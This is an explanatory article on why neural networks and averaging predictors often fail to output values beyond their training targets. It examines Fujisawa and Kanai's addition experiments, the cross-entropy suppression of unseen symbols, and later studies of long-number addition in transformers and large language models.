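# Why a trained network's outputs stay within the range of its training targets

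## What does it mean for outputs to stay within the training range?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, people collect examples of a task, each pairing an input with its correct output, called the target. A computer then adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs come close to the targets. The target range is the interval from the smallest target to the largest.

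Some networks, given a problem whose answer is larger than every training target, output a number no larger than the largest target, even when the rule behind the examples is as simple as addition. Fujisawa and Kanai (2022) found this when they taught small networks to add in *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension*. Their explanation, which we will call the loss argument, was that predicting numbers outside the range "does not contribute to minimizing loss". To judge this argument, one needs to know what a loss is and distinguish the two ranges that a problem can fall outside.

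### Targets and loss

A loss function takes a target and an output and returns a number that is small when the two agree. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, describe training as minimizing the average of this number over all training examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares to finding low ground in the dark by repeatedly letting a ball roll a little and then stopping it. The ball's position represents the current parameters, and its height represents the loss, J. Each step changes every parameter θ to θ − ε·∂J/∂θ, where ∂J/∂θ is the slope of the loss with respect to θ and ε is a small step size. The ball comes to rest where the ground is nearly flat, in a valley that may not be the deepest.

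All of the slope comes from the training examples. *The New Associationism* (2026) describes the signal as "local and per-example", meaning that the computer scores the network on individual pairs and adjusts the parameters accordingly. An input that is missing from the training set adds no term to the average, so it has no direct effect on training.

When a network outputs a single real number, the standard loss is squared error, (y − f(x))², where y is the target and f(x) is the output. For a target of 2000, an output of 1900 gives a loss of 10,000, and an output of 1990 gives a loss of 100. If several examples share an input but have different targets, as with noisy measurements, the output with the lowest average squared error is the mean of those targets.

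Many networks, including language models, choose from a list of symbols instead. A network that does addition this way writes 2800 as a 2, an 8 and two 0s, and for each position it assigns a probability to every symbol on the list. The loss is then cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct symbol. With p = 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and with p = 0.01 it is about 4.6. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) contrasts this loss, which grows without limit as p approaches zero, with squared error on the same probability, which never exceeds 1. For these networks, the target range refers to the number that the symbols spell.

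### Inputs outside the range, answers outside the range

Suppose the training examples are additions of two numbers, each between 500 and 1500. The sums then run from 1000 to 3000, which is the target range. The input range is the region that the training inputs cover. In *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues (2019) define it as a box bounded by the smallest and largest training values of each input feature. A new input lies outside the box if any of its features falls beyond those limits. For the addition task, the box is a square with sides running from 500 to 1500. Extrapolation is prediction for an input outside the box.

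In 400 + 1600, both numbers lie outside the input range, so solving it requires extrapolation, but the answer, 2000, is in the middle of the target range. In 2000 + 2000, both the inputs and the answer, 4000, lie outside their ranges. If a network fails on 400 + 1600, the cause must be some trouble with unfamiliar inputs, since a ceiling on its outputs would not rule out 2000. Getting that sum right would be successful extrapolation, but it would not show whether the network could ever produce 4000.

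People confuse the two cases partly because both are called extrapolation. In *Known Unknowns*, a paper on predicting the properties of materials, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) note that extrapolation in their field can refer to new kinds of material or to new property values. Fujisawa and Kanai concede that the word has no precise, agreed meaning.

Familiar inputs can also have an out-of-range answer. This cannot happen when the training set covers the full square of additions, because two numbers no larger than 1500 never add up to more than 3000. It does happen when the training set leaves out the pairs in which both numbers are large. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *TabularMath*. They turned school mathematics problems into small programs, ran each program on many inputs to make a table, sorted the rows by answer and held back the top fifth. With 102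 rows for training and 26 for testing, 96.2% of the test answers were above every training target, while 82.3% of the test rows had every main input inside its training range.

### Four things an output can do

A predictor can behave in several ways when the correct answer lies outside the range of its training targets. The outputs below are invented examples for a model whose largest training target is 3000.

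| Behaviour | Correct answer 3200 | Correct answer 4000 | Correct answer 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the edge | 3000 | 3000 | 3000 |
| Drifting to a middle value | 2800 | 2300 | 2050 |
| Soft cap | 3100 | 3500 | 4200 |
| Continuing past the edge | 3200 | 4000 | 6000 |

A model that stops at the edge levels off at or near the largest training target. A model that drifts turns back towards roughly the average target, so more extreme problems get less extreme answers. Under a soft cap, there is no strict limit, but the output falls further short as the correct answer gets more extreme. A strong soft cap can keep every output inside the range as far as anyone has tested, and with only a few test cases it may be indistinguishable from stopping at the edge.

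A model can predict values beyond the training range and still be wrong. The best table-reading model that Cheng and colleagues tested was TabPFN v2.5, a network trained in advance on many artificial tables. They measured its performance with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the mean of the test answers, and negative for anything worse. On the school problems, when nearly every answer lay above the training range, its median R² was 0.76, compared with −1.67 for always guessing the largest training target. Its predictions therefore followed the trend upwards, but only 7.8% of them were correct after rounding to whole numbers. The constant guess was correct 3.9% of the time, because some answers equalled the largest training target. Accuracy alone would therefore have made TabPFN look much like a model stuck at the edge of the range, and distinguishing the two requires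 looking at the outputs themselves.

### Predictors that average their targets

For some older methods, staying in the target range is a matter of arithmetic. A nearest-neighbour predictor finds the training inputs closest to the new one and averages their targets. A kernel average uses all the targets but gives the closer examples more weight. A regression tree sorts inputs into groups, its leaves, through a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the first number above 750?", and returns the mean target of the leaf in which the new input lands. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, put all of these into one form:

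prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here the y's are the training targets, and the weights depend on the new input. In a tree, each example in the same leaf as the new input has a weight of one divided by the number of examples in that leaf, and every other example has a weight of zero.

In all three methods the weights are zero or positive and add up to 1, so no prediction can lie above the largest training target or below the smallest. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu, 2019) states this for random forests, which average the predictions of many trees. Replacing every target in the sum with the largest one, M, makes no term smaller and brings the total to M × 1, so the original prediction was at most M. The same step with the smallest target gives the lower limit. Both limits hold for any new input.

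A network trains on three examples: 500 + 500 = 1000, 1000 + 1000 = 2000 and 1500 + 1500 = 3000. The new problem is 2000 + 2000.

- The single nearest neighbour is 1500 + 1500, so the prediction is 3000.
- A tree with one split at 750 puts the two larger examples in the same leaf and returns 2500.
- The examples lie three, two and one steps away from the new input. A kernel average with weights in inverse proportion to distance therefore gives them 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11, and returns about 2364.

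For 10000 + 10000, the nearest neighbour still gives 3000 and the tree still gives 2500. The kernel average falls to about 2037 because the three examples are almost equally far from this problem, so each weight approaches one third. Plain averaging can therefore make outputs stop at the edge of the training range or drift toward its middle, without any gradient descent.

Staying within the training range is a disadvantage when the data have a trend. Zhang and colleagues forecast corn yields in Iowa, which have risen over the years with better maize and better farming. A random forest fitted to past seasons can never forecast a record yield. For 2015, its root mean square error was slightly more than 10% higher than that of ordinary linear regression, though unusually hot, dry seasons may also explain some of the forest's general weakness on these data. The limit can also be an advantage.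 *ForeCal* (Nigam, 2024) uses a random forest to correct a classifier's probabilities because the results then stay between 0 and 1.

The guarantee holds only when no weight is negative. Linear regression also predicts a weighted sum of training targets, as Curth and colleagues point out, but its weights can be negative. If we fit a straight line to the three additions above, the weights for 2000 + 2000 are −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3. They add up to 1, but the prediction is 4000, which is above all three targets. A small change to a random forest also removes the guarantee. In the simulations in *Progression* (2024), an ordinary random forest predicts constants outside the data, while a local linear forest, which fits lines instead of taking means, continues in a straight line.

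Sources disagree about whether boosted trees can predict outside the training range. Boosting builds trees one after another, fits each to the errors that remain, and adds their outputs together. Cheng and colleagues group boosted trees with random forests as unable to exceed the largest training target. Nigam writes that boosting can predict outside the training range, and a small example shows how. The training examples are 500 + 500 = 1000, 1500 + 500 = 2000 and 500 + 1500 = 2000, and the model starts from the mean target, 1667. A first tree splits on the first number and adds 333 when it is large. A second tree splits on the second number and adds 500 when it is large. For 1500 + 1500, both trees add their corrections and the model predicts 2500, which is above every training target. Boosted trees do level off eventually, because each tree is constant beyond its last split, but not necessarily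 at the largest target. In practice, the ability to exceed that target may help little. On the school problems in TabularMath, boosted trees gave the exact answer for at most 0.2% of the held-back rows.

### Why a network is different

A neural network's outputs are not guaranteed to stay within the range of its training targets. Its last step typically multiplies internal values by learned weights and adds the results, and nothing forces those weights to be positive or to sum to 1. The simplest network for the addition task computes w₁a + w₂b + c from the numbers a and b. Once training has brought w₁ and w₂ to 1 and c to 0, it returns 4000 for 2000 + 2000. Larger networks contain parts that can restrict the output, such as layer normalisation, which rescales internal values to a standard size. But any such limit depends on the network's weights and need not be related to the largest target.

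A network may stay within its training range even if it is able to predict values outside it. Segal and colleagues held back the materials with the highest 5% of values and trained several models on most of the rest. In their plots for two properties of solids, two established neural networks made no predictions above the training values, and neither did ridge regression, a linear method whose outputs have no upper limit. So a lack of high predictions is weak evidence that a model can't make them.

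The training examples do not determine what the network does outside them either. Dubois and colleagues observe that infinitely many functions agree with the true one everywhere inside the input range and differ from it elsewhere. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) makes the same point about any finite window of training data. In the addition task, for example, one function always returns a + b, while another returns a + b up to a sum of 3000 and 3000 for any larger sum. Both have a training loss of zero, so any preference between them must come from something else in the network's design or training, which is called its inductive bias.

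## What happened when small networks were taught to add?

Fujisawa and Kanai trained three kinds of network to add numbers between 500 and 1500, then tested them on smaller and larger numbers. In one of the three, the region of correct answers ended where the training targets ended, which they explained with the loss argument.

### The design

The networks were trained on 40,000 random pairs of whole numbers from 500 to 1500. Another 5,000 pairs were used for validation, which checks the networks on new problems of the same kind. About a million such pairs exist, so the training set covered only 4% of them, and the networks could not do well on validation by memorising. The test set had 50,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 2500, each with at least one number below 500 or above 1500.

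The networks read and wrote numbers as strings of separate digits, so nothing in the format indicated that 3 is more than 2. The loss was cross-entropy, and an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

The simplest network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), passed the whole problem through four layers of units. Seq2seq read the symbols one at a time while updating an internal summary, and a second part of the network used that summary to write the answer. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, let each position in the string draw directly on every other position. Fujisawa and Kanai trained each design ten times from different random starting points, with 100 passes through the data. From each run they kept the version that did best on the validation pairs. Both the loss and this choice depended only on sums between 1000 and 3000.

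| Network | Parameters | Correct on validation pairs | Correct on test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1.3 million | 6.91% (± 0.48) | 0.97% (± 0.08) |
| Seq2seq | 3.3 million | 99.92% (± 0.20) | 1.34% (± 0.64) |
| Transformer | 3.2 million | 85.99% (± 5.63) | 13.45% (± 3.26) |

The figures are averages over the ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The MLP barely learned to add. Seq2seq solved almost every problem inside the training square but almost none outside it. The Transformer made more mistakes than Seq2seq inside the square but solved ten times as many problems outside it.

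### The band from 1000 to 3000

Fujisawa and Kanai plotted each test pair as a point, with one number on each axis, and coloured it by whether the answer was correct. The Transformer's correct answers extended somewhat beyond the training square, but only where the sum was in the target range, between 1000 and 3000.

The region's edge along the diagonal a + b = 3000 is the best evidence that the answers themselves mattered. This edge separates 2000 + 900 from 2000 + 1100, although 2000 is equally unfamiliar in both problems and 900 and 1100 are both familiar. If the network had trouble only with unfamiliar inputs, we would expect vertical and horizontal edges, at particular values of the first or second number.

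Fujisawa and Kanai make the loss argument in a single sentence, which begins "This would be because". The wording marks it as a conjecture, and none of their experiments tests it. They could have tested it by changing the loss or by adding a few larger targets to an otherwise unchanged training set.

The ten Transformers also succeeded on different parts of the test area, although they differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. The loss argument cannot explain these differences, since the loss was the same each time.

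### How much of the failure the band explains

Simple geometry shows how well a network could do on this test without ever leaving the band, a figure the paper does not give. The test pairs are spread evenly over a square with sides of 2500, excluding the training square, which has sides of 1000. The remaining area is 6,250,000 − 1,000,000 = 5,250,000, which divides as follows.

| Correct answer | Area | Share of test pairs |
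|---|---|---|
| Below 1000 | ½ × 1000² = 500,000 | 9.5% |
| From 1000 to 3000 | 2,750,000 | 52.4% |
| Above 3000 | ½ × 2000² = 2,000,000 | 38.1% |

A network that added perfectly but could only output answers inside the band would therefore score about 52%. The Transformer scored 13.45%. If all of its correct answers were in the band, it solved only about a quarter of the problems with answers there. Out of every 100 test problems, it would then have missed about 39 with answers inside the band, as well as the 48 or so with answers outside it.

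The band explains even less of Seq2seq's failure. The model's 1.34% accuracy means it solved at most 2.6% of the problems with answers in the band, so unfamiliar inputs were enough to make it fail, even on sums like 300 + 1800.

### Other readings of the same results

The result is harder to interpret because the edges of the band happen to fall on round numbers. Every sum from 1000 to 2999 has four digits and begins with 1 or 2. Only 1500 + 1500 gives a sum that begins with 3, and that pair had about a 4% chance of being in the training sample. So a network that doesn't output numbers above its largest target would have almost the same upper limit as one that doesn't output 3 as the first digit. At the lower edge, a sum below 1000 has fewer digits than any training answer had.

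The errors are ambiguous in the same way. In one run, nearly half of the network's answers were either correct or off by exactly 1000. Fujisawa and Kanai conclude that most errors came from carrying, the step in which a 1 moves to the next column. But a network that gets the last three digits of 3400 right and can't write a 3 in front of them will write 2400, which is also off by 1000.

Some outputs did leave the target range, so the range was not a hard limit on what the network could output. When Fujisawa and Kanai plotted predictions against correct answers, they saw stripes where the correct answer was about ten times the prediction, because the network had stopped writing one digit too early. No sum in the test exceeds 5000, so these predictions were around 500 or lower, well below the smallest training target. These errors have little to do with the size of the answer.

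A second training run tested whether the edge would move. The training numbers ranged from 500 to 2500, so the largest possible target was 5000, and the test numbers went up to 5500. The network was now stable near the training square but unstable in an area above the line a + b = 5000. The limit therefore seems to depend on the training data rather than being fixed at 3000. However, the run widened the range of inputs as well as targets, and 5000 is another round number, so the result does not show which of these factors determines where the edge falls.

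### Earlier experiments

Fujisawa and Kanai describe their results as consistent with *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019), in which Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues trained networks on millions of school-style mathematics questions written as text. In both studies, the Transformer outperformed the other networks on problems outside the training conditions. In the earlier study, it answered 50% of those questions correctly, and the best recurrent network answered 43%.

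The studies differ on addition. Saxton and colleagues report that their networks did well at adding and subtracting larger numbers than in training. Their training set was much bigger and covered many kinds of problem, so large numbers may have appeared as answers to other questions. Their networks could not add more numbers than they had seen in one training problem. They also failed on some sums with very small answers. When asked for 1 + 1 + … + 1, they were correct up to six 1s, answered 6 for seven of them, and gave other wrong answers after that, though they could handle longer sums of varied and much larger numbers.

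Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, trained a small network to recover the value of a written number from its embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word. They trained it on 80% of the whole numbers from −500 to 500 and tested it on numbers from −2000 to 2000. With embeddings from the language model BERT, predictions outside the training range were usually near the highest training value. With embeddings from an older method, word2vec, they fell almost steadily as the true number rose. The training targets and the squared-error loss were the same in both cases, so the way the predictions failed depended on how the input was represented.

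### Sums of up to a hundred digits

In their second experiment, Fujisawa and Kanai used GPT-NeoX, a language model with 20 billion parameters, pretrained on a large collection of text. They gave it 100,000 questions of the form "What is a + b?", with numbers of 1 to 100 digits. It answered 650 correctly. Another 32,819 answers were wrong numbers, and the remaining 66,531 contained something other than digits.

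GPT-NeoX's numerical answers tended to stay between 10¹⁰ and 10⁴⁵ even when the correct sum was far larger. Its errors became large at around 20 digits, the length of the longest answers to the addition problems from Saxton and colleagues' dataset in its training text. This looks like the band from the first experiment on a larger scale, but the comparison is weak because a number near 10⁴⁵ has more than twice as many digits as those answers, and because the rest of the training text contained other numbers, so the model's true target range is unknown. The model was also bad at shorter sums. If the lengths of the two numbers in each question were independent, about 4,000 questions had no number longer than 20 digits, and the model solved at most 16% of them.

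Large models became much better at long addition in the few years after these results, and later studies show more clearly how they fail. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and told them to write only the answer. Accuracy still fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

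Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. Some models lined the numbers up wrongly, as if one of them had an extra zero at the end. Others made a carrying error in a column that added up to exactly 9 or 10, such as answering 20 for 11 + 19. Together these accounted for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it processes digits in groups of three. None of this suggests a ceiling on the size of the answer, and some models even produced numbers far longer than the correct sum, sometimes thousands of digits long.

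How errors build up with length is less clear. Bie and colleagues found that carrying mistakes were roughly independent, so a sum with n difficult carries comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of a slip at each one. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, reject independent errors for every model they tested, because accuracy stayed high for short problems and then fell faster than such a formula allows. The two findings may be compatible, since Bie and colleagues looked at sums with exactly 15 difficult carries, while Hou and colleagues varied the length, and the chance of a slip may rise in longer problems. A model may also switch methods. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), a formula for accuracy at each length failed for Gemini Pro on ordinary addition but fitted once the prompt made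 the model follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure.

The most recent results are from 31 October 2026. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, asked ten language models nearly the same question that Fujisawa and Kanai used, with 20 sums at each length. The table shows the number of correct answers for the three strongest models and for two whose weights are public.

| Model | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
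|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

At the lengths where GPT-NeoX got fewer than one sum in a hundred right, the best models now make no mistakes on 20 problems per length, though a sample that small could miss an occasional error. Some of the improvement comes from letting these models reason at length before answering, whereas Bie and colleagues had asked for the answer alone. Many of the remaining failures happened because a model reached its limit on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used up its 32,768 tokens on 17 of the 20 longest sums. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 failed, they gave complete answers with wrong digits.

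### Adding beyond a known limit

Adding hundred-digit numbers correctly does not show that a model can exceed its target range, because a single thousand-digit number in the training text would put all of these sums within that range. Experiments that control the training lengths are more informative.

*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) compares two ways of teaching addition to small Qwen language models, both using practice problems of up to 12 digits. In the first, the researchers trained a small set of extra weights on these problems in the usual way, and accuracy fell as the numbers grew. In the second, an AI agent wrote new weights directly into the models, without training. All ten attempts produced a model that added perfectly at every length up to 30 digits. The agent could run the model only on sums of up to 12 digits, but it could ask for the model's accuracy at greater lengths,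 and in one attempt it used this to correct a faulty version.

Fujisawa and Kanai had argued that more training data would never remove the problem, because a network would still fail on sums longer than any it was trained on. The written weights show that this failure is not inevitable, since this kind of network can represent a rule that works on longer sums. Ordinary training on short sums did not produce that rule.

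Training can sometimes teach a network to add numbers longer than those it trained on, though with errors. In *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026), small networks learned to write sums backwards, starting with the last digit, so that each carry was available when needed. The best network averaged 87.2% accuracy on these longer sums, which had 33 to 48 digits. The test supplied the correct earlier digits at every step, so the network would probably complete fewer sums on its own.

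Mohsenvand removed the need to generalise to longer sums. His system uses a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters that could not solve any of the ten-digit sums by itself. An ordinary program gives the model one column at a time, with two digits and a possible carry, and the model returns the column's total, which is never more than 19. Only 242 such inputs exist, including those with blank cells, and the model was trained on all of them. The system then solved every sum in the test, including all 20 with a thousand digits. Those answers were far larger than anything the model had produced in training, but it had already learned every column total they required.

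## Does the loss argument hold for networks that output symbols?

When a network writes its answer digit by digit, the loss depends only on the probability of each correct symbol, not on the size of the number the symbols spell. Any limit the loss imposes must therefore come from how training affects particular symbols.

### A symbol that is never correct

At each position in the answer, the network computes a raw score for every symbol, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

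pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / (exp(l₁) + exp(l₂) + … + exp(lₙ))

If t is the correct symbol, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log pₜ = −lₜ + log(exp(l₁) + exp(l₂) + … + exp(lₙ))

The slope of L with respect to a logit lᵢ has two parts. The log term contributes exp(lᵢ) divided by the sum, which is pᵢ. The term −lₜ contributes −1 only for the correct symbol. The slope is therefore pᵢ − 1 for the correct symbol and pᵢ for every other symbol. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so each example raises the logit of the correct symbol and lowers all the others.

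Suppose the network gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, and the correct digit is 2. With a step size of 1 applied directly to the logits, the logit for 2 rises by 0.9 and the logit for 7 falls by 0.1. If 7 is never correct, its logit falls on every example, but by less each time. Once its probability p is 0.001, an example lowers the logit by only 0.001. The slope never reaches zero, so the logit has no lower limit. If the other logits stay fixed, 1/p grows by about the step size with each example, so p eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

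Fujisawa and Kanai trained their networks with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) show in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that this gives rare symbols larger updates than plain gradient descent would. The updates that push down the probability of a digit that is never correct should therefore shrink more slowly than the probability itself.

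For single symbols, any probability the network gives to a symbol that is never correct raises the loss, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the correct symbol gets less. The loss argument, that predicting something unseen brings no benefit, is therefore weaker than it could be.

### Digits and lengths in the addition data

Fujisawa and Kanai's training answers all had four digits and, with at most one exception, began with 1 or 2. Each of the four million examples the network processed in training therefore lowered the first-position logits of 0 and 4 through 9, and almost all of them lowered that of 3 too. In the last three positions, 3 was the correct digit about a tenth of the time, so the network learned to write 3 there.

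The end-of-sequence symbol, which the network writes to finish its answer, always came after the fourth digit. Training lowered its logit at the first four positions and raised it at the fifth. To leave the band at either edge, the network would have to write a symbol that training had suppressed at that position. An answer below 1000 would need an early end symbol, and an answer from 3000 upwards would need a first digit of 3 or more.

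Training did not fully suppress the end symbol. When the Transformer stopped one digit too early, it wrote that symbol at a position where every training example had lowered the symbol's logit.

An experiment could separate a limit on numbers from a limit on symbols by leaving out all training pairs with sums above 2500. Correct answers should stop at 2500 if the network avoids numbers above its largest target, but could continue to 2999 if it only avoids unfamiliar first digits. The test isn't perfect, because the network might also learn from the training data that a first digit of 2 is never followed by a digit above 5.

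Another test would leave a gap in the middle of the training range, for example by removing every pair with a sum from 1700 to 1799. Predicting 1750 would then do as little to reduce the training loss as predicting 3500. If the network still got sums in the gap right, missing targets alone could not explain why it fails above 3000.

No study seems to have run either test on this task. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) came closest to a gap experiment in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*. They removed every problem containing a two-digit number and trained a small transformer on the remaining 7,655 additions of one-digit and three-digit numbers. The model could not add two-digit numbers, although their sums, from 20 to 198, lie well inside the target range. This result does not clearly support the loss argument, because 60% of pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 100 or more, and the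 three-digit problems had covered answers of that size. The unfamiliar length of the inputs is enough to explain the failure.

Leaving out a digit reduced accuracy less than leaving out a length. Lee and colleagues also trained networks on three-digit addition problems in which the numbers being added never had a 5 in a particular place. When answers were written last digit first, the networks solved 66% of problems with a 5 in the excluded place if that was the units place, 94% if it was the tens place and 85% if it was the hundreds place. A network can therefore apply what it learns about a digit in one place to another place, at least for digits in its input.

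### Correct answers below every target

*Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to separating numbers from symbols, though the researchers were studying input length. They trained small transformers with cross-entropy on addition problems in which the longer number had exactly n digits. With n = 6, no target was below 100,000. The network still solved 100% of the test problems with numbers of one to four digits, whose answers are all below 20,000.

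If the network's outputs could not fall below the smallest training target, it could not have produced any of these answers. In a stricter run, both numbers in each training problem had four digits, so no target was below 2000. Accuracy was 100% on one-digit and two-digit problems and 72.6% on three-digit problems, and again every correct answer was below the target range.

The format of the answers helps explain this success. Xu and colleagues fill unused places with zeros, so all answers have the same length and the network never needs to stop early. The training targets also included zeros in each of these places. With n = 6, for example, the sixth digit from the right is 0 in sums such as 500,000 + 500,000. But no target had zeros in both the sixth and seventh places, because it would then have been below 100,000. The network combined digits it had been trained to output in each place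 into numbers that were never targets.

The network did not do the same with unfamiliar symbols. Xu and colleagues describe training data in which both numbers begin with a digit of 6 or more, so every sum has an extra leading digit, which is always 1. The trained network also writes a 1 in that place for shorter numbers, where the correct digit is 0. We would expect this error if training limits the symbols a network outputs, whereas a limit on numbers would not fit its successes on small sums.

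### Whether suppression carries over to new problems

The slope of the loss describes what happens on training examples, but a symbol's logit also depends on the input. The network computes the logit as the dot product of two vectors (lists of numbers), e and h. The vector e belongs to the symbol and is the same at every position in every problem, while h is the network's internal state at a given position in a given problem. The dot product, e·h, is large when the two vectors point in similar directions.

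As Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk show, when a symbol with probability p is not the correct one, plain gradient descent changes its vector by −εp·h, where ε is the step size. On a new problem with internal state h′, this step changes the symbol's logit by

−εp(h·h′)

If h′ points in roughly the same direction as h, the logit falls on the new problem too. If they are at right angles, the logit does not change, and if they point in opposite directions, it rises. The formula covers only the last layer, and training also changes the earlier layers that produce h and h′. Still, it shows that the network could output a leading 3 for 2000 + 1500 even after millions of examples lowered that digit's logit on smaller sums. Whether it does depends on how it represents the new problem, which the training loss does not determine.

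The effect on symbol vectors occurs in language models. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) traces a general loss of quality in these vectors to the part of the slope that pushes rare symbols away from the internal states of other targets. In an extreme case, other symbols' vectors can surround a symbol's vector, so that some other logit is always at least as high. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 public models for symbols that could never be the top choice and found them in 13 (*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*). This is a hard bound on which symbols a model can rank first, but it is a risk mainly when a model has far more symbols than its internal state has dimensions. Fujisawa and Kanai's Transformer had about a dozen symbols and 256 dimensions, so such a bound is very unlikely there.

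Researchers also disagree about how independently a transformer learns each digit of a number. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation between its progress on different digits and concluded that it can handle them independently. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports a more direct test, on sums of four numbers written last digit first. When the researchers removed the loss for the hundreds or thousands digit, the network failed to learn lower digits, even though the loss for those was unchanged. This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changed the training signal, although adding four numbers is also a harder task. If the digits do affect one another, the loss at one position is a poor guide to what the network will write there on a new problem.

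### What the network returns for longer numbers

Xu and colleagues' networks failed completely on numbers longer than those in training, and the wrong answers followed a formula. A network trained on numbers of up to n digits returned

(a mod 10ⁿ) + (b mod 10ⁿ)

Here "mod 10ⁿ" means keeping only the last n digits. With n = 4, 91234 + 15678 should give 106912, but the formula gives 1234 + 5678 = 6912. Across the networks, answers on longer numbers matched the true sums 0% of the time and the formula between 99.5% and 100% of the time. *It Ain't That Bad* (2023) had already described the pattern.

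Training covered every combination of digits and carries in the first n places, counting from the right. In place n + 1, the correct symbol was always 0 or 1, because that place held only a carry. In all higher places it was always 0. Xu and colleagues argue that the network therefore cannot write the other eight digits in place n + 1 when a longer problem requires them.

The formula's largest possible output is 2 × 10ⁿ − 2, which is also the largest possible training target. But the network's outputs don't tend toward this maximum when the correct answer is large. The network ignores the leading digits of the inputs, so its answer to 20001 + 10002 is 3, far below the smallest target.

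Suppressed symbols and ignored inputs would both produce these errors in ordinary addition. Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment that distinguishes these two causes, where the correct answer was the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 101, every answer lies between 0 and 100 however long the inputs are, so no answer is outside the target range. They trained the networks on numbers of up to four digits.

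| Modulus | Accuracy, 4 digits | Accuracy, 5 digits | Accuracy, 9 digits | Predicted for long numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 101 | 100% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.99% |
| 150 | 100% | 33.2% | 33.7% | 33.3% |
| 151 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.66% |

The predictions are based on the assumption that the network ignores every digit above the fourth. With a modulus of 100, those digits never change the remainder, because 10,000 is a multiple of 100. With a modulus of 101 they usually do, and the answer is right only when the ignored parts add up to a multiple of 101, which is about one time in a hundred. For five-digit numbers the ignored parts add up to 18 at most, so the network should always be wrong, and it was.

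The networks were trained to output every answer, so a limit on outputs cannot cause these failures. The digits that the network ignores were always zero in training, so nothing in the training data required it to use them. This problem of unfamiliar inputs would be enough to cause the errors in ordinary addition even if training had suppressed no symbols.

Xu and colleagues present the formula as a consequence of a theorem, but the theorem is informal and assumes unlimited training. Other functions fit the same training data, so the evidence that these networks learned the formula comes from the experiments.

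### How the network encodes position

The failure also depends on how the network represents each digit's position. All the networks above used absolute position encoding, which gives every position its own learned marker. In training, the markers for the higher places appeared only with zeros. Relative encoding represents the distances between symbols, so a rule learned for the tens and hundreds can also apply to the thousands and beyond.

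Xu and colleagues predict that a network with relative encoding, trained on n-digit numbers, will fail on fewer than 1 in 10ⁿ⁻¹ longer problems, those in which a carry has to travel further than it did in training. They did not test this themselves, but they cite other groups' experiments in which transformers trained on sums of up to 5 digits could add 20-digit numbers, and one trained on up to 20 digits could add 100-digit numbers.

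*Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer* (Patriota, 2024) went further, using a special training method and a matching procedure for producing the digits. Its transformer, trained to add two-digit numbers, was correct on every test sum of up to a thousand digits.

Even with the same encoding, the training loss does not determine how a network handles longer sums. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports ten runs on sums of up to 40 digits. All ten reached a training loss of nearly zero, but their accuracy on sums of up to 100 digits differed greatly. The loss also could not explain the differences among Fujisawa and Kanai's ten Transformers.

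### When the answer has to be longer

In ordinary text output, a larger number often needs more symbols, so the end symbol can also limit how large an answer gets. If every training answer has at most four digits, the end symbol is always correct at the fifth position, and training lowers the logits of all ten digits there, including the one a five-digit answer would need.

Lee and colleagues' experiments show how strong a length limit can be. They trained a network to write out its working when adding numbers of up to three digits, then gave it 8465 + 3541. It copied the numbers as 8, 4, 6 and 3, 5, 1, dropping a digit from each, and answered 1197. When the researchers supplied all the working, so that the network only had to copy out the result, 12006, it wrote 1206, which has four digits, the same as the longest answers in its training.

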